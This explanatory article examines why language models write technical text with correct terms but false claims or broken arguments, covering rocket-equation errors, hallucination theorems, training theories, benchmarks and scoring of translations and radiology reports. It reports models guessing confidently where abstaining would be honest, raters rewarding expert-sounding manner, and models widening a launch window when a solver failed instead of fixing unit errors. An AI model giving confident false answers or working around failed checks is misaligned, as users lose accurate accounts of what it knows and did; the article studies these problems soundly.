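# Technical writing by language models: correct terms, factual reliability and coherence

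## What it means for technical writing to be right in its terms and wrong in substance

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in an enormous body of earlier writing. Students, engineers and scientists use these models to explain unfamiliar subjects, draft reports and write parts of research papers. The models use a field's terms as a specialist would, write equations in the usual notation and attach the usual units. Even when all of this is correct, a passage may be false, or its statements may be true but not support its conclusion.

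Describing this failure takes three separate measures. *Term accuracy* is the share of technical terms and symbols in a text that belong to the field and are used in ways its specialists would accept. *Factual reliability* is how often checkable claims are true across many questions and repeated tries. A single answer is weak evidence of it, since a model may write an equation correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. *Coherence* is whether the claims fit together and the conclusion follows from them.

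"Technically correct" here means correct in vocabulary and form, which is all that term accuracy covers. *Fluent nonsense* is text with high term accuracy and polished form whose claims or argument fail. It often contains a *hallucination*, a plausible-sounding but false statement or nonexistent source that a model produces, but the reasoning can also fail when every sentence is true.

### A rocket equation with the wrong logarithm

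The rocket equation gives the change in speed that a rocket gets from its propellant, leaving aside gravity and air resistance:

Δv = v_e ln(m0/mf)

Δv ("delta-v") is the rocket's change in speed, v_e is the speed of the exhaust as it leaves the rocket, and m0 and mf are the rocket's mass before and after the burn. When the rocket throws a little mass backwards, it gains as much momentum as the exhaust carries away, so m dv = −v_e dm. Dividing by m and adding up the small steps from m0 down to mf means integrating 1/m. The integral of 1/m is the natural logarithm, which is why ln appears in the equation.

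For an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres per second and a mass ratio m0/mf of 5, the rocket equation gives a Δv of about 4,830 m/s, since the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.609. If a model writes log10, the logarithm to base 10, in place of ln, the logarithm becomes 0.699 and the answer falls to about 2,100 m/s. Every term still belongs to rocketry, and the units are still metres per second because a logarithm is a pure number whatever its base. The wrong formula also correctly gives zero for a rocket that burns nothing and more speed for more propellant, but all its other results are too low by a factor of 2.3.

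The passage around the error can also be coherent. If the text goes on to say that a rocket with 2,100 m/s available cannot make a manoeuvre that needs 4,000 m/s, the conclusion follows from the number. The text fails only on factual accuracy, and checking that takes someone who remembers the derivation or has a worked example to hand. An engineer who used the wrong version to find the mass ratio for 4,830 m/s would get about 41 instead of 5.

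A text can also be true with few technical terms. "A rocket that burns off four-fifths of its starting weight ends up going about 1.6 times as fast as its own exhaust" gives the result of the same calculation in plain words, assuming the rocket starts from rest in empty space.

### True premises and a false conclusion

Ion engines, which use electricity to accelerate charged atoms, have high specific impulse. A rocket can leave the ground only if its thrust is greater than its weight. Therefore ion engines suit launches.

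Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false. Specific impulse measures how much push an engine gets from each unit of propellant. NASA's *Specific Impulse* gives it as the exhaust velocity divided by g0, the standard acceleration of gravity, so its unit is the second. Thrust is the force itself, equal to the mass of exhaust per second times its velocity. A designer can therefore raise thrust by making the exhaust faster or by expelling more of it each second, according to the course notes *What is Jet Propulsion?*.

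An ion engine expels a very small amount of exhaust at very high speed. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of a 2023 trajectory-design competition, in which an imagined asteroid-mining ship has a specific impulse of 4,000 seconds, a maximum thrust of 0.6 newtons and a starting mass of up to 3,000 kg. Its exhaust leaves at about 39 km/s, but only at a rate of some 15 milligrams per second. This works very well in space, where, by the rocket equation, a year of steady thrust adds about 6.9 km/s for less than 500 kg of propellant. On the ground, the engine could not lift the same ship, which weighs about 29,400 newtons, some 49,000 times its thrust.

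The argument skips a short calculation. The rocket's weight determines the thrust it needs, as NASA explains in its guide for students, and dividing that thrust by the specific impulse gives the flow of propellant. For the mining ship, this is about 0.75 kg per second. Accelerating that much propellant to 39 km/s would take nearly 580 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. The ship would have to carry a source of that power, whereas a chemical rocket gets its power from burning the propellant.

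A reader could easily miss the gap in the argument, because thrust and specific impulse do belong in the same discussion. Embry-Riddle's *Rocket Engines*, a university textbook chapter, lists both high thrust and high specific impulse as aims for a launch engine. But the argument omits the premise it needs to connect them, that high specific impulse brings high thrust, and that premise is false.

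Changing the last line to "therefore ion engines do not suit launches" makes every sentence true, but the argument is no better because it lacks the premise that ion engines have low thrust. Someone checking the text claim by claim would now pass all of it, so coherence must be measured separately.

### Two hoaxes from before language models

In 1996 the cultural-studies journal *Social Text* published an article on quantum gravity by the physicist Alan Sokal, who announced three weeks later that it was a parody. Sokal (1997), in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, says he gathered real statements about physics and mathematics by well-known intellectuals and invented "a nonsensical argument linking these quotations together". The editors admitted that they could not understand the physics, and they asked no physicist to read the article. Sokal concluded only that the editors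 of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty. He called the experiment uncontrolled and denied that it proved a whole field to be nonsense, or even its standards to be generally lax. The hoax also does not isolate the effect of vocabulary, because by his own account the article flattered the editors' politics and came from a convenient ally with credentials. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg adds that an economist might send a magazine arguments that he thinks are false but that are actually sound, so acceptance proves little until someone examines the content. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, mentions the hoax as a related example when introducing a controlled experiment on readers.

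In 2005, three MIT graduate students, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote a program that generates random computer-science papers, complete with graphs and citations. According to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, the program uses a hand-written context-free grammar, a list of rules for replacing placeholders with ready-made phrases until no placeholders remain, and its aim was "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". The students sent two of its papers to a conference that they suspected of low standards. MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reports that the conference accepted "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy" and rejected the other. The episode showed that a program containing no facts about computing can fill a paper with the field's terms, and that some outlets will print the result. It didn't show that an expert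 reviewer would have been fooled, because the conference accepted "Rooter" as a non-reviewed paper. In 2013, two large publishers, IEEE and Springer, removed more than 120 SCIgen papers from their sites, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. SCIgen meets only half of the definition of term accuracy. "Byzantine fault tolerance" is a real term, but the grammar inserts it wherever a phrase of that type fits, and a computer scientist who reads a whole paragraph will notice.

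### How a language model is trained

SCIgen's developers wrote its rules by hand, whereas a language model acquires its patterns from text. *RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) summarises this process. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a run of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters, over trillions of tokens, to make the token that really came next more probable. It maximises the sum of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_t−1) over all positions t, where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it.

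Suppose a model is trained on a textbook page that contains the rocket equation. After "Δv = v_e", the model gives some probability to "ln", some to "log" and a little to thousands of other tokens, and training raises the probability of "ln". The training loss is a sum over all the tokens on the page, and "ln" enters it in the same way as a comma, even though the truth of the equation depends on "ln".

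The model writes by drawing the next token according to the probabilities it has computed, adding that token to the text and repeating the process. Two requests for the same equation can therefore produce different equations.

This first stage is pretraining. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses (supervised fine-tuning), and afterwards reward it for answers that human or AI raters approve of (*preference training*). A reward can also come from testing the result. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, connected language models to a rocket-flight simulator. He found that the leading models of the time had strong baseline knowledge of rocketry but made poor use of simulation results when revising a design, and their performance levelled off below that of humans. He also trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning,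 and it outperformed both the leading models and the human experts.

### Rocketry questions in 2023 and now

In February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Brumfiel (2023) showed the chatbot's writing to two rocket scientists for *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science*, a story for the US broadcaster NPR. Tiera Fletcher called the description of the rocket equation true and factual, but the equation itself was missing too many variables to work. ChatGPT also bungled the thrust-to-weight ratio, which the ion-engine argument leaves out, and produced several versions of the rocket equation, some better than others. Paulo Lozano of MIT reviewed about half a dozen results and called them a fail. Image generators did no better, drawing good-looking engines with no opening for the exhaust.

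This was a reporter's trial of a few outputs, so it can't establish an error rate, but it is a clear early record of correct terms used around a wrong formula. The experts Brumfiel interviewed doubted that the problem would be easy to fix. The linguist Emily Bender said that ChatGPT was "not actually designed to get things right", and the article pointed to Meta's science model, Galactica, which the company had taken down within days. For school mathematics, this pessimism was soon out of date. By mid-March, Brumfiel (2023) reported that the next version did "much, much better" on simple problems.

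Models now handle textbook formulas well, and their errors have shifted to harder material. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) scored models' final numbers and reasoning separately on 420 calculation problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flight. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, came within 1% of the right number on 51.9% of the problems and within 10% on a further 29%. An AI judge scored its reasoning out of 100, and the scores depended heavily on how familiar the topic was. It averaged 93.1 on Newtonian theory, a staple of the field, and 12.0 on viscous interaction, a niche subject. Giving it a calculator added only about two points and did not improve its choice of formula.

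One of their cases is a real counterpart to the ion-engine argument with the true conclusion. The task was to prove that certain aerodynamic coefficients stop depending on Mach number (speed as a multiple of the speed of sound) when that number is very high. GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion with correct algebra, but it started from a theory that holds only up to about Mach 3. The judge gave the proof 20 out of 100, though it would have passed a test of the final answer alone.

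On longer tasks, models can also get better at planning without producing a solution that works. Del Campo and colleagues asked models to plan the asteroid-mining campaign and had an AI judge score the strategies against 26 criteria written by expert competitors. The average score rose from 9.3 for GPT-4 Turbo to 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no attempt to turn a plan into working trajectories passed the competition's validator. The most serious and widespread cause was inconsistent units and coordinates, such as mixing kilometres with metres. Models repeatedly entered a distance in the wrong unit and, when the solver failed, responded by widening the launch window.

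Models score lower on unpublished research problems, but their scores are rising fast. More than fifty physicists wrote a test of such problems called CritPt. The Decoder reported in late 2025 that the best model at the time scored 9.1%, and Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7%. A stricter CritPt score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least four of five tries. This score comes closer to measuring factual reliability, because a user normally sees only one try.

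Engineers who build rockets with language models have mostly stopped using the model for calculations. Pak and colleagues let a model run the design process but used ordinary engineering software to estimate stability, trajectory and weight. Four of their rockets flew on 3 May 2026. All were stable in flight, and two could fly again afterwards. The two that carried altimeters reached 276 and 479 metres, against predictions of 339 and 570. He, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RocketAgent*, go further with a system for designing thrust chambers, the part of the engine where the propellant burns. They cite the risk of unsupported model output as a reason for numerical checks. Conventional programs do the calculations, engineers approve any consequential change, and a proposal that fails a check does not change the accepted design.

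## Theories of why models learn the vocabulary before the facts

In early 2023, ChatGPT used the right terms to describe rockets but got the rocket equation wrong. The simplest explanation is based on how often terms and facts appear in training text. "Specific impulse" appears many thousands of times, usually near "thrust", "propellant" and "seconds", and each occurrence adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards using the term with those words. The specific impulse measured in a single test of an experimental engine may appear only once, so the model has far more opportunities to learn how the term is used than to learn that figure.

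### General patterns first, individual facts later

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed a small model learning the vocabulary before the facts. They trained it on varied biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. The model first learned the overall distribution of each attribute. After "holds a degree in" it gave a degree subject, and it gave common subjects more often than rare ones. Its score then stopped improving at the level of an ideal predictor without information about any individual. The model began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

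During the plateau, the model usually used the correct terms, but what it wrote was true only by chance. As soon as the plateau ended and the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, though it was less confident about them than about people who were.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order in models asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, a small model picked the name that had occurred more often, in this case France. Later it favoured whichever name came first or last in the question, and then it began to pick the larger country. It reached this last stage only if the training text contained enough correct comparisons. When these made up 0.01% of the text, the model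 never reached this stage; at 0.1% it did so after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1% within the first thousand. Evening out how often each country's name occurred weakened the early preference for common names, so word frequency was a cause of that preference. The stages came in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, although the models skipped a stage on some tasks. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial grammars also learn the broadest patterns first and the narrower restrictions later.

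Language models need repetition to retain facts. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that each encounter with a new fact raised the probability that the model would state it, and that this probability then fell until the next encounter. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that accuracy on trivia questions rose with the number of relevant training documents, though less so when the model could look documents up. The number of mentions only loosely predicts whether a model will retain a particular fact. *LMEnt* (2025) reported that models learned some facts with ten or fewer mentions and forgot some with more than a thousand during training.

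If frequency is the main cause, models should become less factually reliable as a topic gets rarer but still use its terms correctly. GPT-5.2 reasoned much worse on niche topics in hypersonic flight, which fits this prediction, although the niche problems may also have been harder.

### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some errors follow from the statistics alone, even when the training text contains no falsehoods. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. With high probability,

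g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε)/n)

where

- g(H) is the probability that a statement from the model is a hallucination;
- n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact;
- MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in those documents, divided by n;
- Mis is the model's miscalibration, the gap between its probabilities and the frequencies in the text it learned from;
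- s measures how far falsehoods outnumber truths, with at least e^s plausible false statements for each true one;
- ε is the chance that the bound fails.

When n and s are large, the last two terms are close to zero, so the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once, minus the miscalibration.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is well calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same frequency in text like its training data. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because, when their probabilities are systematically too high or too low, rescaling them lowers the training loss.

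If one statement is removed at random from the training data, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of statements whose fact appears only once therefore estimates how often the next statement from the same source will contain a fact that the training data lack. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to new statements. Because it cannot distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones, nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

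Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They start from an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a given text is valid:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of plausible errors. A classification rule accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is this rule's error rate on a test made half of valid texts and half of random errors. The last term, δ, is again a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and their frequency in the training distribution.

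The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. A false text that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the judge rejects valid texts, calibration still makes the model write rejected texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. At most |V| of the rejected texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability of writing a rejected text, and the rest must come from errors.

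### When 20% of birthdays appear once

Suppose that a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and that 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues showed that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, here 100 million. The singleton rate sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, which gives 0.20. The smallest number of wrong answers that any question has is m, here the 364 other days of the year. For a perfectly calibrated model δ is zero, and the bound is

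0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18.

The model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model gets no more than about 20.1% wrong, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound approaches 20% when the data set is very large. With a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops below 8%, and with ten thousand the bound is negative, so it places no limit on how low the error rate can be.

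The errors come from questions about people whom the data never mention. About 20% of new questions from the same source are about such people, and a guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model can memorise the birthdays of people whom the data mention once, so it need not make errors about them. National capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound allows a perfect score.

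*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each item using only the previous one. The models were trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share stayed below the once-only share because miscalibration also rose, as the bound permits. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them, cut hallucination by up to 40%.

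### Where the bound applies and how abstaining escapes it

The theorems assume that facts are arbitrary, that falsehoods far outnumber truths, that questions come from the same source as the training text, and that the model is calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original framework also has no notion of truth beyond its source, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia could not contain. They prove that the calibration assumption is unnecessary. In this setting, a model that writes anything outside its training data will with high probability hallucinate, and more data alone will not prevent this.

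That result does not rule out accurate original technical writing, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and much of physics and mathematics breaks this assumption. For example, the rocket equation determines the Δv of a rocket that nobody has built, even though that value is not in the training data. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts and see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. The rocket equation itself can be derived and is repeated very often, so the bound does not explain why a model would write log10 instead of ln in it.

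The theory also has trouble explaining why models have been notorious for inventing references. Most publications appear many times, on researchers' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' references, so singletons should be rare among them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which presents the newest version of the theory, attributes the invented references to a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it is a different cause, and the singleton rate cannot predict how large its effect will be.

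A model can avoid all errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no mistakes but is badly calibrated, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its answers than in ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, those straight out of pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point to a general audience. However, a model that never errs has to leave about a fifth of the questions in the birthday example unanswered.

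### Why guessing pays

When developers train and select models after pretraining, they could reward them for saying "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

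A penalty for wrong answers can give abstaining a higher expected score than guessing. Under one such rule, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If a model answers and is right with probability q, its expected score is q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if q is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing is better than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

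Kalai and colleagues tested abstention on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the safer version lower. When each error lost a point, the safer version scored higher, 0.52 to 0.43. When the researchers also included the scoring rule in the question, the procedure scored higher at every penalty. With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the procedure scored below zero, worse than a model that always abstained.

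The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a known remedy. Determining how much hallucination these scores have caused is harder and would require training the same model under both kinds of scoring.

### Raters who cannot check the content

Preference training may add a different incentive. A rater who knows no physics can still compare the tone, structure and vocabulary of two explanations of ion engines. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, argue that such raters act as "experts in rhetoric" because they cannot judge truth beyond their own knowledge. Training then teaches the model to sound like an expert without giving it an expert's grounding or professional responsibility. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect training to remove obvious untruths, but they worry that reliability on easy questions makes users less willing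 to doubt the answers to hard ones.

The claim that preference training improves a model's manner more than its accuracy rests on an argument, not an experiment, and some evidence points the other way. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Ordinary raters can recognise many of those, so both claims may be right. Preference training should improve accuracy where raters can check the answer, and mainly improve manner where they cannot. A good test would compare the same model before and after preference training, on questions its raters could have checked and questions they could not.

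### Form without meaning

The theories so far explain falsehoods in terms of frequency and reward. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) make the more basic objection that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.

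In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can reply with praise, which A may find sensible because A supplies the meaning. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because nothing in the earlier messages tells it how to answer.

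If the argument is right, a model trained on text will fail when the answer depends on the things the words refer to and the text contains no similar exchange. Readers will also credit the model with meaning that they supplied themselves. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies, but current chatbots answer it sensibly. Defenders of the argument can reply that the web, unlike the islanders' cable, is full of advice on bears. This reply is fair, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because few questions are unlike anything on the web.

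Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from text combined with data that connect the text to something else, such as images. Many current models train on images and on the results of running code, so the octopus example describes their text-only pretraining but not all of their training.

### Talking a specialty without practising it

The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a less absolute distinction. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they separate contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialty, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do without being able to do the work. A sociologist, a science journalist or the manager of a large experiment may acquire interactional expertise through years of conversation with specialists.

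Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars and black holes send out. In a game that *Nature* reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered questions about the field set by another physicist. Nine other specialists compared the answers without names. Seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has passed two such games.

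Collins passed because his answers held up when specialists read them closely, so his is not a human case of fluent nonsense, though it is easy to mistake for one. Interactional expertise includes good technical judgement but not the ability to design the detector or do the calculation. If language models had it, they would be reliable on questions that practitioners settle by talking.

Collins and Evans would not credit a system that has only read with interactional expertise. They rank knowledge from a field's papers below such expertise because the literature does not show which papers the specialists ignore. Collins and colleagues call this knowing what not to read, and say that people learn it face to face, inside expert groups. They add that language models will usually give the mainstream answer anyway, because in technical subjects the mainstream dominates the internet. Their theory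 therefore predicts that models will answer standard questions well but do poorly on questions that depend on unwritten judgement. Collins's 2026 tests of chatbots used questions of the second kind.

The theory also explains some of the trust people place in models. Before chatbots, almost anyone who could speak fluently about a specialty had spent years among its specialists, so fluency was a reasonable sign of expertise. Language models learn to speak this way from text, so their fluency is not a sign of expertise.

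### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar from the bullshitter. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true and may well say true things. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to language models. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They argue that the same process produces both true and false sentences, and that its purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it.

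"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, and the paper argues that ChatGPT's output is at least that. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. Whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit depends on whether a chatbot can have intentions, and the paper is more cautious about that.

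Sarah Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that the charge of bullshitting fits some systems and not others. Fisher argues that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable safeguards can add this assessment. A model that checks a source or runs a calculation before it replies is less open to this charge than the ChatGPT of 2023.

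A second reply draws on work, cited by Kalai and colleagues, showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct. In the experiment with stated penalties, the models also abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, which they would not do if they were completely indifferent to truth. They were still badly overconfident at the higher penalties, so they may be better described as tracking their own reliability a little but acting on it too seldom.

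Under the bullshit thesis's definition, a system that is right 99% of the time could still be producing bullshit, so error rates provide little evidence for or against the thesis. Testing it requires checking whether a model's answers change when only their truth varies, with style and plausibility held fixed.

### The case that prediction teaches content

The strongest objection to all these views is that predicting technical text well enough requires a model of what the text is about. For example, a worked problem might give an exhaust speed, a mass ratio and the resulting Δv. Exhaust speeds from 2,000 to 4,500 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, and mass ratios from 2 to 20 in steps of 0.01, give about 4.5 million combinations. No textbook collection covers them all, so a model that has only memorised examples will do badly on new ones. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, which here means multiplying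 the exhaust speed by the natural logarithm of the mass ratio, because that gives the right answer for every combination.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model's internal activity still encoded which pieces stood on which squares, and when the researchers altered that encoding, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position. This counts against the claim that a model trained only on the form of language can learn nothing beyond form. However, Othello is a favourable example, because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a physics paper leaves out much of what happened in the laboratory.

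This view is consistent with models learning vocabulary first. Getting the grammar and the usual terms right removes a large part of the loss on a page, while getting "ln" right instead of "log" removes a tiny part, so models learn the content late. Chan and colleagues found that their models began with crude shortcuts and learned the right comparison with enough relevant text, although some bias towards common names remained. The disagreement with Bender and Koller is therefore about what models eventually learn, not the order in which they learn it.

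Training on checkable answers adds a signal that word prediction lacks. If a program tests the final number, or a proof checker such as Lean tests every step, the reward depends on mathematical content, such as the "ln" in a formula, and not on punctuation. This training can also favour steps that people rarely write down. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained further to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Simonds's small rocket-design model also improved through training of this general kind, with rewards based on a flight simulator. AI proofs of open mathematical problems are hard to explain as rearrangements of familiar phrases.

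The extra signal covers only what the checker tests, so a test of final answers would miss a faulty derivation like GPT-5.2's Mach-number proof. Rewarding only correct answers also brings back the incentive to guess. If this account is right, reliability should depend more on how easily a machine can check a kind of claim than on how hard people find it, and a model could be more trustworthy on a new integral than on an engineer's birthplace.

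## How terms, claims and arguments are scored automatically

Terms are the easiest to score automatically, because a program only has to compare words. To score a claim, the program needs a trusted source to check it against. To score an argument, it has to work out which claims the conclusion depends on, and few measures are designed to do this.

### Terms in translation

The most developed term measures come from machine translation, where a dictionary sets the correct translations in advance. In the latest round of the Conference on Machine Translation's competition on technical texts, WMT (2026) gave teams documents of about 2,000 words and dictionaries of prescribed translations, such as the Polish "wał rozrządu" for "camshaft". The *terminology success rate* is the percentage of terms that a system translates as the dictionary prescribes. If "camshaft" occurs five times in the English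 and the Polish text has "wał rozrządu" four times, the rate for that term is 80%. A separate consistency score measures how often a translation departs from its usual rendering of a term. Teams also had to translate with no dictionary and with a dictionary of random words from the texts, so the organisers could measure how much the technical terms themselves helped.

Systems now do about as well as people on this measure. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) reports that the best system averaged 95.7% over two language pairs, compared with 96.4% for the human reference translation. From English to Polish, one system scored 97.2% and the human translation 93.6%.

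Scoring translations against a glossary can penalize good ones, because following the glossary sometimes produces bad prose. One glossary gives "boot lid" and "trunk lid" the same Polish translation, so a sentence that mentions both must repeat the term to get full marks. When Liao and Melero's system varied the wording, CometKiwi, which estimates translation quality, scored the smoother version 0.13 higher even though it didn't follow the glossary. Exact matching can also reject legitimate variants of a term. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) lists many, including "data set" and "dataset", and "word error rate" and "WER".

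Results are worse in some other settings. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşçe, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on English–Turkish scientific texts with 10,157 expert-validated term pairs. Models still fall well behind human experts at following expert terminology, according to the summary of results in GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026).

The terminology success rate doesn't measure whether a translation is true. "The camshaft controls the valves" and "the camshaft does not control the valves" contain the same terms, so a translation that drops the "not" still scores 100%. The measure also needs a source text and a glossary. When a model writes an explanation from scratch, it has no prescribed terms, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether it used terms acceptably.

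### The right organ and the wrong finding

A lost "not" matters more in radiology, where models draft reports from scans and researchers score each draft against a radiologist's report. Many of the scores are F1 scores. Precision, P, is the share of items in the draft that also appear in the radiologist's report. Recall, R, is the share of items in the radiologist's report that also appear in the draft. Then

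F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

*RadEval* (2025) explains what the common measures count as an item. CheXbert F1 compares 14 disease categories, each marked present or absent. RadGraph F1 compares entities, meaning body parts and observations, and the relations between them. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives its formula as

RadGraph F1 = ½ (F1_entity + F1_relation).

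Suppose the radiologist wrote "moderate pulmonary oedema" (fluid in the lungs) and the draft has "no pulmonary oedema". A score that compares only the words counts both "pulmonary" and "oedema" as matches. RadGraph also labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain, but the reversal lowers the score only in versions that compare these labels. Even then, one reversed finding in a report with 20 entities lowers the entity score only from 1 to 0.95. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes RadGraph and similar scores as "largely insensitive" to whether a finding is present or absent, though the developer that published it was also promoting its own scoring method.

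In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether several measures could tell a faithful rewrite from one that reversed the meaning. They used 599 passages from radiology reports, each with one rewrite of each kind, and a measure passed if it scored the faithful one higher. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, passed on 45% of the passages, with ties counted as failures. RaTEScore, which compares medical entities and is meant to handle negation, passed on 62%. GREEN, which uses a language model to find errors, passed on 98%, and the researchers' own measure, RadSEM, passed on all but two passages. They did not test RadGraph F1.

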